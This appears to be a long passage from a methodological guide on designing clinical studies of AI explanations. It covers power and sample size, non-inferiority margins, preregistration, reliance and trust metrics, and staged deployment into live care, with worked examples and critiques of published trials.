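The last row is the gain from adding heatmaps to the standard model's predictions in the Michigan trial. The imaging studies had a median of ten clinicians, which would give five per arm. A study of that size can reliably detect only a gain of about 17 points, or 19 with a more exact calculation for small samples, and hardly any explanation is likely to help that much.

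These figures assume a similar task, equal groups, no dropouts and roughly normal scores. They are minimums because they ignore how the heatmap's effect varies between films. The correlation of 0.5 is a guess. At 0.3, the study would need 46 clinicians instead of 33, and at 0.7 it would need 20. The paired design also assumes that everyone reads 50 films in each arm, so each person does twice the work.

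Basing a study's sample size on a published effect is risky. If heatmaps really add 4.7 points, an exact repeat of the study by Senoner and colleagues would have only about a three in four chance of a significant result. If they add 3 points, which is well inside the confidence interval, 65 clinicians per arm are far too few. Hillis and Schartz recommend starting from the smallest effect that matters clinically and recalculating if the study is unaffordable.

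*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation (2026)* warns that small studies also exaggerate the effects they do find. With five clinicians per arm and the same spread, a difference is statistically significant only if it reaches about 12 points. If the true gain is 4.7 points, any statistically significant gain the study finds will be at least two and a half times the true one.

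The same reasoning applies to the planned pneumonia study, where the heatmap should raise the share of wrong predictions that doctors reject by 10 percentage points. Each doctor sees three sets of 20 films, one per arm, and each set includes six wrong predictions. We assume doctors reject half the wrong predictions without a heatmap, and the heatmap's effect has a standard deviation of 10 points between doctors and 10 points between films.

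Under these assumptions, the study needs about 130 doctors. With 20 doctors, it could reliably detect only a gain of about 20 points. If the team doubles each set to 40 films, with 12 wrong predictions, it needs about 52 doctors. Each doctor then reads 120 films instead of 60, but total readings fall from 7,800 to 6,240. Six wrong predictions per set are too few unless doctors are very easy to recruit. A team with pilot data should replace these guesses with estimates from that data and simulate the study a few thousand times, using the mixed model it plans to fit.

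A drawback of longer sets is that clinicians may change how they respond to the AI as they go. Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, found that only 51 of 274 randomised trials of algorithmic assistance dealt with this. They separate the immediate effect of first getting the help from the habituation effect, which is how much the benefit changes once people are used to it. A heatmap might slow doctors down for the first ten films and help them afterwards, or they might stop looking at it after 50.

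To measure both effects, Wang and Baiocchi propose giving some clinicians the help throughout, giving others none, and starting or stopping it at random times for the rest. This design requires more clinicians than a simple comparison. A smaller study can at least record the order of the films and check whether the heatmap's effect differs between the first and second halves.

### What a null result means

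Zhu and colleagues asked 16 clinicians, mostly doctors and nurses, to judge either dialysis patients' risk of death or pregnant patients' risk of premature birth. Each clinician assessed five patients with AICare and five from the record alone. The study had no prediction-only arm, but it shows that a small study can rule out little.

The researchers could analyse accuracy for only eight of the clinicians. Their accuracy was 72.5% with AICare and 62.5% without it (p = 0.619). Each clinician assessed five patients per condition, so the 10-point difference is between 29 and 25 correct answers out of 40.

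Zhu and colleagues' data can't show that AICare preserved accuracy, although they describe accuracy as "comparable" and say that AICare reduced mental workload without compromising it. Judging by the published spreads, and assuming that each clinician's two scores were unrelated, the 95% confidence interval for the change in accuracy runs from about 20 points worse to 40 points better. The p-value of 0.619 implies an even wider interval, so the results don't make either a large improvement or a large decline unlikely for these clinicians.

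Hillis and Schartz therefore recommend reporting the confidence interval, not only whether the result was significant. If the smallest worthwhile gain in accuracy is 5 points, an interval from −2 to +3 shows that the explanation's effect on accuracy is too small, while an interval from −2 to +12 leaves the question open, even though neither result is significant.

To show that an explanation does no harm, a team needs a non-inferiority study. Before collecting data, the team chooses a margin, the largest loss it would tolerate. The study succeeds only if the whole confidence interval is better than that margin. The size of the study depends on the distance between the margin and the true effect. In an example from Hillis and Schartz, the new test is truly better by 0.02 and the margin is a loss of 0.03, so the study needs as many readers and cases as one designed to detect a difference of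 0.05.

A tighter margin requires more clinicians. In the earlier hospital example, the heatmap stopped being worthwhile if doctors rejected about 1.1 percentage points more of the right predictions. The published test by Senoner and colleagues implies that radiologists' rates of following right predictions had a standard deviation of about 17 points. With that spread and the same clinicians in both arms, a study with a 1.1-point margin would need about 1,800 clinicians if heatmaps made no difference to acceptance of right predictions, but only about 19 if heatmaps raised it by 9.7 points, as they did for those radiologists. A margin of 5 points would cut the 1,800 to about 90, but it would allow up to 900 new errors a year in that hospital.

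### Fixing the analysis in advance

To preregister a study, a team posts a dated plan in a public registry before it collects data. The plan should name the primary outcome, the smallest worthwhile effect, the number of clinicians and cases, the exact model and the rules for excluding people. Without it, the team could try accuracy, balanced accuracy and sensitivity, with and without the slowest clinicians, and publish whichever result looks best.

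Exclusion rules need particular care. Senoner and colleagues preregistered theirs, one of which removed anyone whose balanced accuracy was more than three standard deviations below their own group's average. If heatmaps badly confused a few radiologists, such a rule could remove the evidence. They report that their findings held when they put back the people they had excluded for misbehaviour or lateness, and every study should include a similar check. Preregistration can't make an analysis correct, because a team can register a statistical model with no term for the cases and then follow it.

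Testing many outcomes produces false positives. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* gives the example of a study with 12 outcomes and four subgroups. If that means 48 tests at the 5% level, the researchers should expect two or three significant results even if the AI has no effect.

Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, show how much correcting for multiple comparisons can matter. In a preregistered experiment, 228 critical care physicians chose treatments for patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and saw AI advice in one of three formats. They chose an optimal treatment in 56.3% of decisions when the AI recommended a single treatment, compared with 47.1% without AI (odds ratio 1.69, 95% confidence interval 1.10 to 2.58). An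 interval that excludes 1 normally means a significant result, but the p-value was 0.077, presumably because the researchers corrected it for the number of comparisons and left the interval uncorrected. Without the correction, the p-value would have been about 0.016, and the study could have been reported as showing that the AI improved treatment.

An explanation study often has two primary outcomes, such as whether doctors reject more of the wrong predictions and whether they avoid rejecting too many of the right ones. The team needs to correct for testing twice if it would claim success on either outcome, but not if it requires success on both. If it requires both and has 80% power for each test, the chance of passing both is only about 64% if the tests are independent, so it should aim for about 90% power on each.

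Subgroup analyses multiply the tests again and leave fewer clinicians in each group. With AICare, accuracy rose by 24 points among the five senior clinicians and fell by 13 among the three juniors. These changes amount to six more correct answers among the seniors and two fewer among the juniors, which is too little data to conclude that the effect depends on experience.

The right test is whether the effect differs between the groups. Gaube and colleagues' study of radiologists and other physicians lacked this test. With two groups of equal size, detecting a difference as large as the overall effect takes about four times as many clinicians. For an effect of 4.7 points, that means about 260 per arm instead of 65. The FDA doesn't expect a study to have enough power for a subgroup unless the company makes a specific claim about it. A team can still report results for the other subgroups, with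 confidence intervals, as ideas for later studies.

Teams should also publish how much clinicians and cases varied, and how strongly each clinician's scores in the two arms were correlated. *Impact of Artificial Intelligence Assistance on Radiologist Performance*, a meta-analysis of studies in which radiologists looked for lung nodules with and without AI, found that none of its studies had reported these correlations or the paired readings, so its pooled confidence intervals are probably too narrow. Anonymised readings, with a code for each clinician and each case, would let others calculate these figures and use them to plan the next study.

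## Measuring decisions, reliance, trust and workload

A study of explanations can measure anything from patients' recovery to doctors' opinions of a heatmap. Outcomes closer to the patient's health should count for more. A study with archived cases can't measure recovery, so its primary outcome, the main measure of whether the explanation succeeded, should usually be the quality of clinicians' decisions.

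| Outcome | Example | Where it belongs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Patients' health | Fewer pneumonia patients need intensive care | Primary in a large trial in live care |
| Treatment | Patients who need antibiotics get them | Primary if the explanation is meant to guide treatment |
| Diagnosis | Doctors identify pneumonia correctly | Primary in most reader studies |
| Reliance | Doctors reject wrong predictions and accept right ones | Primary if the claim is about catching or accepting predictions |
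| Time and workload | Doctors spend six seconds longer on each film | Secondary, unless the claim is about saving effort |
| Understanding | Doctors can predict what the model will do | Secondary |
| Trust, confidence and preference | Doctors say they trust the AI | Secondary |

The outcomes lower in the table help to explain a result. If a heatmap doesn't improve diagnosis, data on understanding and time may show whether doctors misread it or never looked at it. Donoso-Guzmán, Kacafírková and colleagues (2025) note in *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare* that most papers concentrate on understanding, trust and performance. Across the imaging studies, results were good for trust but mixed for safety, which is a reason not to treat these outcomes as interchangeable.

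### Sensitivity, specificity and the cost of errors

Sensitivity is the share of patients with a disease whom the clinician identifies. Specificity is the share of patients without it whom the clinician clears. If doctors read 100 films, 20 of which show pneumonia, sensitivity depends on their answers for those 20 films and specificity on their answers for the other 80.

| | Pneumonias found | Healthy patients cleared | Sensitivity | Specificity | Accuracy |
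| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Prediction only | 16 of 20 | 72 of 80 | 80% | 90% | 88% |
| Prediction with heatmap | 18 of 20 | 68 of 80 | 90% | 85% | 86% |

The heatmap lowers accuracy by two points, but it prevents two missed pneumonias at the price of four false alarms. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how bad each error is. If *p* is the share of patients with the disease and *w* is the number of false alarms that would be as bad as one miss, then:

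> cost per patient = *p* × (1 − sensitivity) × *w* + (1 − *p*) × (1 − specificity)

If a miss is as bad as five false alarms, the weighted error is 0.28 with the prediction alone and 0.22 with the heatmap, so the heatmap is better. But if only 5% of the hospital's patients have pneumonia, the figures are 0.145 and 0.168, and the prediction alone is better. The team should therefore use the hospital's own figure for *p*, especially if the study deliberately included a higher share of pneumonia cases. It should agree on *w* with clinicians and patients before collecting data, and publish the result for several values of *w*, since people will disagree about the right one.

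Clinicians can also rate their suspicion, say from 0 to 100, instead of answering yes or no. The team can then calculate the area under the curve (AUC), as in the MRI study of aortic tears. Suppose a doctor gives 80 and 40 to two patients with pneumonia, and 60 and 20 to two without. There are four ways to pair a patient who has pneumonia with one who doesn't. The patient with pneumonia has the higher rating in three of them, so the AUC is 0.75.

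If a heatmap made this doctor add 15 points to every rating, the AUC would stay the same. But if the doctor prescribes antibiotics for ratings above 50, both patients with pneumonia would now get them instead of one, and the number of healthy patients who get them would not increase. The AUC measures how well a clinician ranks patients, so a study that reports it should also report the decisions.

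### How far advice moves a decision

A crude measure of reliance is how often clinicians change their answer after seeing the AI's suggestion. In *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, physicians prescribed drugs for simulated patients, saw the AI's suggestion, and could then revise their doses. They revised them in 105 of 228 trials (46%). The advice evidently mattered, but this figure doesn't show how much the doses changed or whether they improved.

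For answers on a numerical scale, such as a dose or an age, researchers often use the weight of advice:

> weight of advice = (final answer − initial answer) / (advice − initial answer)

Suppose a sonographer first estimates that a fetus is 150 days old, the model estimates 170, and the sonographer settles on 165. The sonographer moved 15 of the 20 days toward the model's estimate, so the weight of advice is 15/20, or 0.75. A value of 0 means the sonographer ignored the advice, and 1 means they adopted it fully. The value is negative if the sonographer moves away from the advice and above 1 if the final answer overshoots it.

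The weight of advice doesn't measure whether the advice improved the estimate. If the fetus is really 152 days old, the sonographer's error grew from 2 days to 13, but the weight is still 0.75. The weight also becomes erratic when the first estimate is close to the advice. If they are two days apart, changing the estimate by three days gives a weight of 1.5 or −1.5, depending on the direction. Nicolson and colleagues therefore excluded cases where the first estimate was within a week of the model's. The Johns Hopkins researchers divided the change in the estimate by the time taken, so their measure also depends on reading speed.

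Collecting the initial and final answers in different sessions creates a further problem, because people who make an unusually low estimate one day tend to make a more ordinary one the next. If the sonographer who said 150 would have said 158 on a second reading without AI, the weight of advice would be 0.4 even though no advice was given. A group that reads the images twice without AI would show how much estimates change without advice.

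### Two reliance ratios

*Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues, 2023) proposes two measures that take the correct answer into account. People answer once before seeing the advice and once after, and the measures count only cases where the first answer differs from the advice.

- Relative AI reliance is the share of wrong first answers that people correct after getting right advice.
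- Relative self-reliance is the share of right first answers that people keep after getting wrong advice.

Suppose clinicians make 200 readings in each arm, with the same first answers in both.

| First answer and advice | Readings | Right in the end, prediction only | Right in the end, with explanation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First answer wrong, advice right | 40 | 24 | 32 |
| First answer right, advice wrong | 20 | 13 | 9 |
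| Both right | 130 | 130 | 130 |
| Both wrong | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 200 | 167 (83.5%) | 171 (85.5%) |

With the explanation, relative AI reliance rises from 24/40 (60%) to 32/40 (80%), while relative self-reliance falls from 13/20 (65%) to 9/20 (45%). Overall accuracy rises by two percentage points because clinicians correct eight more of their own errors and give up only four more correct answers for wrong AI advice.

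When these clinicians disagreed with the AI, the explanation made them 20 percentage points more likely to accept right advice and also 20 points more likely to accept wrong advice (from 35% to 55%). They therefore got no better at telling good advice from bad. Their accuracy rose only because the AI was right in two out of three disagreements. With a model that was right in one out of three, the same change in behaviour would have lowered their accuracy.

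Schemmer and colleagues call reliance appropriate if people with the AI do better than either the people or the AI alone. In this example, the clinicians' first answers are right 75% of the time and the AI is right 85% of the time. Clinicians who see explanations meet the standard, with 85.5% of their final answers right, while those who see only the prediction miss it, with 83.5%. A team could therefore truthfully report that explanations led to appropriate reliance, even though clinicians had become much worse at resisting bad advice. The results should therefore include both ratios.

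Experiments have produced similar patterns. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), people who saw explanations with examples had lower relative self-reliance than people who saw no explanations (95% confidence interval 1.0% to 24.6% lower). They also had higher relative AI reliance than people who saw only feature scores.

*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports that written explanations raised appropriate reliance by 2.1 points with one form of advice and 3.8 with another. Participants overrode wrong advice 37.7% of the time with explanations and 40.0% without, which was not a significant difference. The paper also tested whether the explanations' effect on how often participants followed the AI differed between right and wrong advice, which is the right analysis and one that few teams run. It found no detectable difference, and so warns against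 concluding that the explanations helped people recognise correct advice.

Schemmer and colleagues tested their own ratios with 200 online participants who judged whether hotel reviews were fake. Highlighting the words that had influenced the AI raised relative AI reliance from 29.6% to 38.9% (p = 0.05). Relative self-reliance fell from 71.9% to 69.5%, but this change was not significant. They infer that participants had not simply followed the AI more often, but the experiment was too small to settle this, since the published test is compatible with anything from a 10-point fall in self-reliance to a 5-point rise.

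Every paper also needs to define "over-reliance", because studies measure it differently. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 studies. Ten used Schemmer and colleagues' approach, ten used an older one that looks only at final answers, and two used a scheme that names each of the eight combinations of first answer, advice and final answer. In the example above, the older approach counts all 30 readings with wrong advice, including the ten where the clinician was wrong from the start, and gives an over-reliance rate of 57% without explanations and 70% with them. Schemmer and colleagues' approach excludes those ten readings and gives 35% and 55%. Of the 22 studies, 20 tested novices, so little of this evidence comes from people doing their own jobs.

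Asking for a first answer changes the task. Schemmer and colleagues acknowledge that people may stick to an answer they have already given, and that this may reduce over-reliance. If emergency doctors will see the heatmap as soon as they open the film, a study that makes them diagnose first will probably make the tool look safer than it is. The team should ask for a first answer only if doctors will also give one in practice. Otherwise, it can report how often doctors accept right predictions and reject wrong ones, which requires only the final answer. The unaided arm then shows how hard each film is for doctors without AI.

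### Ten clinicians and the age of a fetus

The ultrasound study by Nicolson and colleagues combined most of these measures. Sonographers normally estimate fetal age by measuring the head and comparing it with a growth chart. In the study, they judged it by eye from a single image of the head, a task at which nobody is an expert. They read the same 65 images in all three stages, with at least 24 hours between stages. The model gave each estimate as a range of about two weeks.

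| Measure | Unaided | Prediction only | With explanation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mean error | 23.5 days | 15.7 days | 14.3 days |
| Estimates within the model's range | 35% | 70% | 73% |
| Weight of advice | – | 0.65 | 0.71 |
| Appropriate reliance | – | 65.8% | 69.2% |
| "I trust the algorithm" (1 to 5) | – | 3.3 | 3.0 |
| Confidence in own estimate (1 to 5) | 3.18 | 3.33 | 3.39 |

The researchers had expected explanations to increase trust, and greater trust to increase reliance and accuracy. Of the measures in the table, only confidence changed significantly between the last two stages. If anything, trust fell. Agreement with "I distrust the algorithm" rose from 2.5 to 3.1 (p = 0.084), and clinicians were less comfortable using such software in their own practice at the end of the study than at the start (3.5 against 4.3, p = 0.046). The model's average error was 9.4 days, so most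 clinicians would have been more accurate if they had copied its estimates.

Nicolson and colleagues adapted appropriate reliance to a numerical answer, since no estimate is exactly right. They compared the model's error with the clinician's own unaided error on the same image. They counted reliance as appropriate if the clinician moved towards the model's estimate when it was closer to the truth, or didn't when it wasn't. This avoids an arbitrary cutoff for a "correct" estimate. However, moving one day towards the model's estimate counts as much as adopting it completely, and someone who copied a good model every time would score well without using any judgement.

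Changes in error varied widely between clinicians. With explanations, six clinicians' errors shrank by 0.2 to 7.1 days, and four clinicians' errors grew by 0.4 to 4.6 days. One clinician, whose error grew by 4.4 days, wrote that the explanations "made me lose interest in what the algorithm thought" and had stopped revealing its predictions. The error grew at least partly because a bad experience with the explanations led the clinician to work without the predictions. Two others had agreed with the model on every image in both stages, so the explanations could change little.

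The fixed order makes the last comparison hard to interpret. The clinicians may have improved with practice, and by the third stage they had already seen the model's estimate for every image. Since the model was much more accurate than they were, they could have learned from those estimates what a fetus of a given age looks like. Having a group repeat the prediction-only stage would have shown how much of the 1.4-day improvement occurs without explanations.

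Nicolson and colleagues also compared errors between stages with independent t-tests, which treat the ten clinicians in one stage as different people from the ten in the next. Differences in skill between clinicians therefore add to the uncertainty. A paired test avoids this, and can be calculated from the change they published for each clinician. The average improvement is still 1.4 days, with a 95% confidence interval from 4.5 days better to 1.7 days worse (p ≈ 0.35). The independent test gives an interval from about 6.6 days better to 3.8 days worse. Both intervals include no change, but the paired test rules out much more harm from the same data. Neither test accounts for how the results might differ with other images.

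The significant rise in confidence has the opposite problem. A signed-rank test comparing the first two stages gave a p-value far below 0.001. With ten pairs, that test can't give a p-value below 0.002, so it must have treated the 650 individual readings as independent. For the same reason, the later rise of 0.06 points (p = 0.014) is probably weaker evidence than it looks.

### Testing whether clinicians understand the model

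Asking clinicians whether they understand an explanation measures how confident they are in their understanding. A better test is to have them predict what the model will do. After some practice cases with heatmaps, doctors could look at new X-rays without seeing the model's output and say whether it will report pneumonia. They could also predict what the model would report if someone erased the "portable" label from the X-ray.

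A doctor can do well on such a test without understanding the model. If the model is right on 90% of films, a doctor who diagnoses every film correctly will predict the model's output 90% of the time. The test should therefore include many of the model's mistakes, and the team should compare the explanation arm with doctors who practised on predictions alone. Explanations shown during the test must not reveal the model's output. In the Michigan trial, for example, heatmaps appeared only when the score was above 50, so seeing one would tell the doctor that the score was above 50.

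Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI*, tested whether a proxy task, such as predicting an AI's answer, can replace a study of real decisions. Online participants saw photographs of meals, and a simulated AI judged whether fat made up more than a certain share of each meal's nutrients. The AI was right 75% of the time. Its explanations either showed four similar meals or listed the ingredients it had recognised. In the first experiment, 183 people were told the true fat content and predicted the AI's answer. In the second, 102 people judged the meals themselves, 65 of them with the AI's recommendations and explanations.

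People predicted the AI's answers equally well whether it explained them with similar meals or ingredient lists (64%). They preferred and trusted the similar meals more, while people who had to judge the meals preferred and trusted the ingredient lists more. When the AI was wrong, those judging the meals were right 63% of the time with similar meals but only 48% with ingredient lists. The prediction task did not reveal this difference in accuracy or which explanation people would prefer when judging the meals.

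Buçinca and colleagues suggest that predicting the AI's output forces people to study the explanation, while people making a decision can ignore it. That is plausible for a doctor with many images to read. A prediction task is still a good way to test whether clinicians can understand an explanation when they try, but it can't show that they will use it. The same caution applies to asking clinicians to think aloud. In a third study, 11 people talked through their decisions about the meals, and their preferences resembled those from the prediction task, possibly because talking made them think harder.

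### Questionnaires, clocks and eye-trackers

Trust is an attitude, so a questionnaire is a reasonable way to measure it. A validated scale is one that researchers have tested, for example by checking that its questions all measure the same attitude. Schemmer and colleagues adapted four statements from earlier scales, such as "In my opinion, the AI is trustworthy", which people rated from 1 to 7. Cronbach's alpha, which measures how consistently people answer related questions, was 0.89 out of a maximum of 1. A high alpha doesn't mean that the answers predict behaviour. The team should use the same questions in both arms and ask about the AI, not the explanation, because people in the prediction-only arm don't see explanations.

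Studies of clinicians have rarely measured trust consistently. *How Explainable Artificial Intelligence Can Increase or Decrease Clinicians' Trust in AI* (Rosenbacke, Melhus and colleagues, 2024) reviews ten studies of how explanations affect clinicians' trust. Five reported an increase, three found no effect, and in two the result depended on the explanation. The studies measured trust with scales of five, six, seven or ten points, with interviews, or by using the clinician's confidence in a diagnosis as a proxy. One had two participants and another had 295. With measures this different, it is impossible to tell whether the results disagree because of the explanations or the way trust was measured.

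Confidence is an especially poor stand-in for accuracy. In the study by Gaube and colleagues, arrows on the X-rays made non-radiologists more accurate but had no significant effect on their confidence, so measuring only confidence would have missed the benefit.

The most common workload questionnaire is the NASA Task Load Index, in which people rate mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, effort, frustration and their own performance. One overall rating after each arm is usually enough, because asking after every film would add to the workload.

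Software can easily record how long each decision takes. In the study by Nicolson and colleagues, time per image rose from 17.2 to 19.6 seconds when clinicians saw explanations. The increase was not significant, but the test is compatible with anything from about 9 seconds faster to 13 seconds slower, so it can't support their conclusion that explanations did not slow clinicians down. Studies should also report times separately for right and wrong predictions, because a heatmap that slows doctors only when the AI is wrong may be working as intended.

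If clinicians have to click to see an explanation, the software should also record whether they do. According to *AI support shifts antibiotic switching decisions*, UK clinicians in a study of software for moving patients from intravenous to oral antibiotics could see explanations but rarely used them. Researchers can learn little from clinicians' decisions about explanations the clinicians never opened.

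Eye-tracking cameras show where clinicians look even when everything is already on the screen. In *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour with safe and unsafe explainable AI*, Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2024) had 19 intensive care physicians examine a mannequin in a simulation suite, with an experimenter playing the nurse. The physicians prescribed before and after seeing a safe or unsafe AI recommendation, which came with four types of explanation at once. Because no physician saw the explanations separately, this design can show which one attracts attention but not which one changes decisions.

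A long look can mean that an explanation is useful, confusing or brightly coloured. *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (2025) reports that dermatologists' eyes paused more often when they disagreed with the AI or the lesion was complex, and interprets this as a heavier mental load. The extra pauses could also reflect careful checking, which a hospital would want when a doctor and the AI disagree. Eye movements are most useful for ruling out an explanation's effect. If doctors never look at the heatmap, it can't have improved their diagnosis.

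### When opinions and behaviour disagree

In *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*, Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2023) asked 86 intensive care doctors to choose doses of fluid and of a drug that raises blood pressure for patients with sepsis. Each doctor judged 16 cases, some unaided, some with the doses other doctors had chosen, some with an AI's suggestion, and some with the suggestion and an explanation listing the features behind it. Compared with the unaided condition, fluid doses shifted by 90 millilitres an hour with the suggestion alone and by 85 with the explanation added, so the explanation had no visible extra influence.

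The doctors rated the explanations around 2 out of 5 for usefulness. Those who rated them higher did not follow the AI's suggestions more closely. Nagendran and colleagues conclude that self-reports are a doubtful way to evaluate explanations. Their data show that a usefulness rating can't replace a measure of influence, but not that the ratings were wrong. A doctor who used an explanation to reject a bad dose would rightly call it useful, but would end up further from the AI's suggestion. Nobody knows the correct dose for these patients, so the study couldn't test whether the doctors who liked the explanations made better decisions.

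Nicolson and colleagues could test this, and their result suggests the opposite. Clinicians who agreed more strongly that the explanations had helped them also tended to improve more (r = −0.74, p = 0.014, negative because improvement meant smaller errors). They may therefore have had some sense of whether the explanations were helping. But with only ten clinicians, the true correlation could be anywhere from about −0.2 to −0.9, and the researchers had examined many other possible predictors. Even if the finding holds, a hospital couldn't use it to decide in advance who should see explanations, because the clinicians gave their ratings afterwards and nothing measured before the last stage predicted who would benefit.

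*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* offers more support for self-reports. People who said they relied on the AI also followed its advice more often (r = 0.425), but this correlation leaves more than 80% of the variation in behaviour unexplained. Reported reliance was more weakly correlated with how often people used the explanations (r = 0.26).

In the experiment with photographs of meals, participants preferred the explanation that left them worse at catching the AI's errors, which is the clearest example of preference conflicting with performance. They were lay people judging food, so the size of the effect may be different in medicine.

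Wagner and Schlippe (2026), in *A User-Centric Analysis of Explainability in AI-Based Medical Image Diagnosis*, surveyed 33 people they call physicians, though 15% were medical students. Participants rated eight explanation formats for chest X-rays and saw one right and one wrong AI diagnosis with each. Across all formats, half trusted the false diagnoses. The favourite format, a box around the disease with a written report, scored 4.18 out of 5 for understandability but led to 32% false diagnoses and another 20% that were partly false. Ratings and results partly agreed, since heatmaps were the least understandable format and also led to the most false diagnoses. With so few X-rays per format, the differences between formats may be due to the X-rays. The survey also did not test participants without AI, so it cannot show how many of the errors came from the AI.

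Research on melanoma shows why a team needs to measure both attitudes and accuracy. Chanda, Hauser and colleagues (2024), in *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma*, tested explanations designed to resemble a dermatologist's reasoning. *Prospective multicenter study using artificial intelligence to improve dermoscopic melanoma diagnosis* summarises the result as a rise in trust and confidence among 116 clinicians. That rise could not establish that the explanations improved their diagnoses. The 2025 eye-tracking study tested accuracy with 76 dermatologists and 16 images, and found that explanations raised balanced accuracy by 2.8 percentage points over a standard AI. If half the images were melanomas, that is about one more correct diagnosis for every two dermatologists. Trust and accuracy both rose in this research, but the evidence for better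 accuracy came from measuring it directly.

### Why higher trust is not a success by itself

Clinicians won't use a tool they don't trust at all. In *Comparison of SHAP and clinician friendly explanations* (2025), clinicians' trust, satisfaction and usability ratings all correlated with how readily they accepted the AI's recommendations. But readier acceptance benefits patients only when the recommendations are right.

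In *Evaluating Explanation Performance for Clinical Decision Support Systems for Non-imaging Data*, Roychowdhury, Lanfranchi and Mazumdar distinguish trust, which is a state of the user's mind, from trustworthiness, which is how reliable the system is. An explanation can raise trust without changing trustworthiness. Buçinca and colleagues cite an experiment in which people trusted a biased model almost ten times as much with misleading explanations as with truthful ones that exposed the bias. If a trust questionnaire had been the only measure, the misleading explanations would have seemed far better.

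In the hotel-review experiment, participants who trusted the AI more corrected more of their own mistakes after right advice, but also abandoned more of their right answers after wrong advice. They filled in the trust questionnaire at the end, so their trust may partly have resulted from their behaviour instead of causing it. Still, the pattern is what we would expect if trust makes people follow all advice more readily.

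It is more informative to ask clinicians, for each case, how likely the AI is to be right. Suppose that with the prediction alone they answer 80% on average when the AI is right and 50% when it is wrong, and that with the heatmap they answer 90% and 70%. Average trust has risen, but the gap has shrunk from 30 points to 20, so clinicians have become worse at knowing when to trust the AI. An explanation that left them at 80% and 30% would be much more useful, even though it would lower average trust.

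## Moving from simulated cases to live patient care

Doctors in a reader study answer one question about one film at a time, with nobody waiting. On an emergency shift, colleagues interrupt them, the patient is in the next room, and a mistake can harm that patient. An explanation that improved decisions in the study may go unread on the shift. An explanation that made no difference in the study might also help on the shift, because a tired doctor may need help that a rested volunteer doesn't.

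### What reader studies leave out

One thing missing from simulated cases is competition for attention. *Generating evidence using electronic alerts during routine care* describes a hospital trial in which pop-up alerts asked clinicians to enrol patients with heart failure. The trial did not involve AI, but it shows how much competition any new on-screen message faces. On days when doctors saw one of the trial's alerts, they also saw a median of 28 unrelated ones. The software showed 1,191 trial alerts to 216 clinicians, who enrolled 23 patients, or about one for every 52 alerts.

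In live care, clinicians also choose whether to look at an explanation. *Advancing Human-Centered AI in Clinical Decision Support* quotes an HIV clinician who would open one only if the predicted risk didn't match their own impression. This would save time, but the clinician would never see the explanation when they and the AI had made the same mistake. A study that always shows the explanation can't reveal this problem.

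Doctors treating real patients can also get more information. In *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate* (Sivaraman, Bukowski and colleagues, 2023), 24 intensive-care clinicians decided over Zoom how to treat four past patients with sepsis. Eleven said a useful next step would be a bedside check, such as an ultrasound scan or raising the patient's legs to see whether more fluid would help. One said they would settle a disagreement with the AI this way. Clinicians can't run these checks in a vignette study, so the explanation may seem more important than it would be on the ward.

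### How intensive-care clinicians handled sepsis advice

The AI in that study sorted patients into 750 groups by their vital signs and test results. For each group, it recommended one of 25 combinations of intravenous fluid and vasopressors, which are drugs that raise blood pressure. Each clinician treated one patient without AI, one with a written recommendation, one with a written recommendation and a SHAP chart, and one with a chart comparing five possible treatments. Sivaraman and colleagues chose moments when the AI's recommendation differed from what most doctors had done.

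Clinicians rated the recommendation 0.83 points more useful on a seven-point scale when it came with the SHAP chart than when it came as text alone. But they chose the AI's treatment about 42% of the time with or without an explanation, compared with 33% when they hadn't seen the recommendation. Each condition had 24 decisions, so the difference is about ten matches versus eight. Clinicians also saw the conditions in a fixed order, so growing familiarity could partly explain the higher ratings.

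Recordings of the clinicians thinking aloud show why the rate of agreement is so uninformative. Seven ignored the AI throughout. Three either followed a recommendation completely or dismissed it, depending on how sure they already were, and two accepted at least part of every recommendation. The other twelve negotiated, for example by taking the advice on fluids but not on vasopressors, changing the dose, or waiting an hour or two to see how the patient responded.

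A live trial that recorded only whether clinicians accepted or rejected the AI's recommendation would misdescribe half of these clinicians. It could also miss an indirect effect. Clinicians chose the senior doctors' majority treatment 63% of the time without AI and 50% of the time with it, though the drop was not statistically significant. When clinicians with AI chose a different treatment from the majority's, it was rarely exactly what the AI had recommended (6 of 36 decisions). Sivaraman and colleagues used a finer measure in their 2026 experiment with 228 physicians, separating treatments the AI mentioned, treatments next to those on a grid of doses, and all others.

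### Four stages and when to move on

A team can move to live care in stages, each riskier for patients than the last. Before each stage begins, the team should write down the criterion for moving on. The thresholds below are examples for the pneumonia model.

| Stage | What happens | Criterion for moving on |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Silent running | The software processes real patients' films, but clinicians don't see the results | Heatmaps are ready within a minute for 95% of films, and accuracy matches earlier tests |
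| Usability testing | A few clinicians use the real screen with invented or past patients | Nobody misreads the display after normal training |
| Small supervised live evaluation | A few doctors use it with real patients while a radiologist checks each film promptly | Doctors look at 70% of heatmaps, and reviewers trace no serious harm to them |
| Randomised trial | Chance decides who sees the heatmap | The gain reaches the smallest worthwhile effect, and harm stays within its limit |

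Silent running shows whether the model works with this hospital's scanners and patients. It also measures how often the model and the doctors disagree when neither can influence the other. If they disagree on only 2% of films, the explanation will have few chances to change a decision, and the trial will need to be very large.

Deploying a system doesn't replace these stages. The insulin model that He and colleagues tested had been giving doses and explanations in real time at a hospital since December 2022, but their evidence about the explanations came from a small study of existing records.

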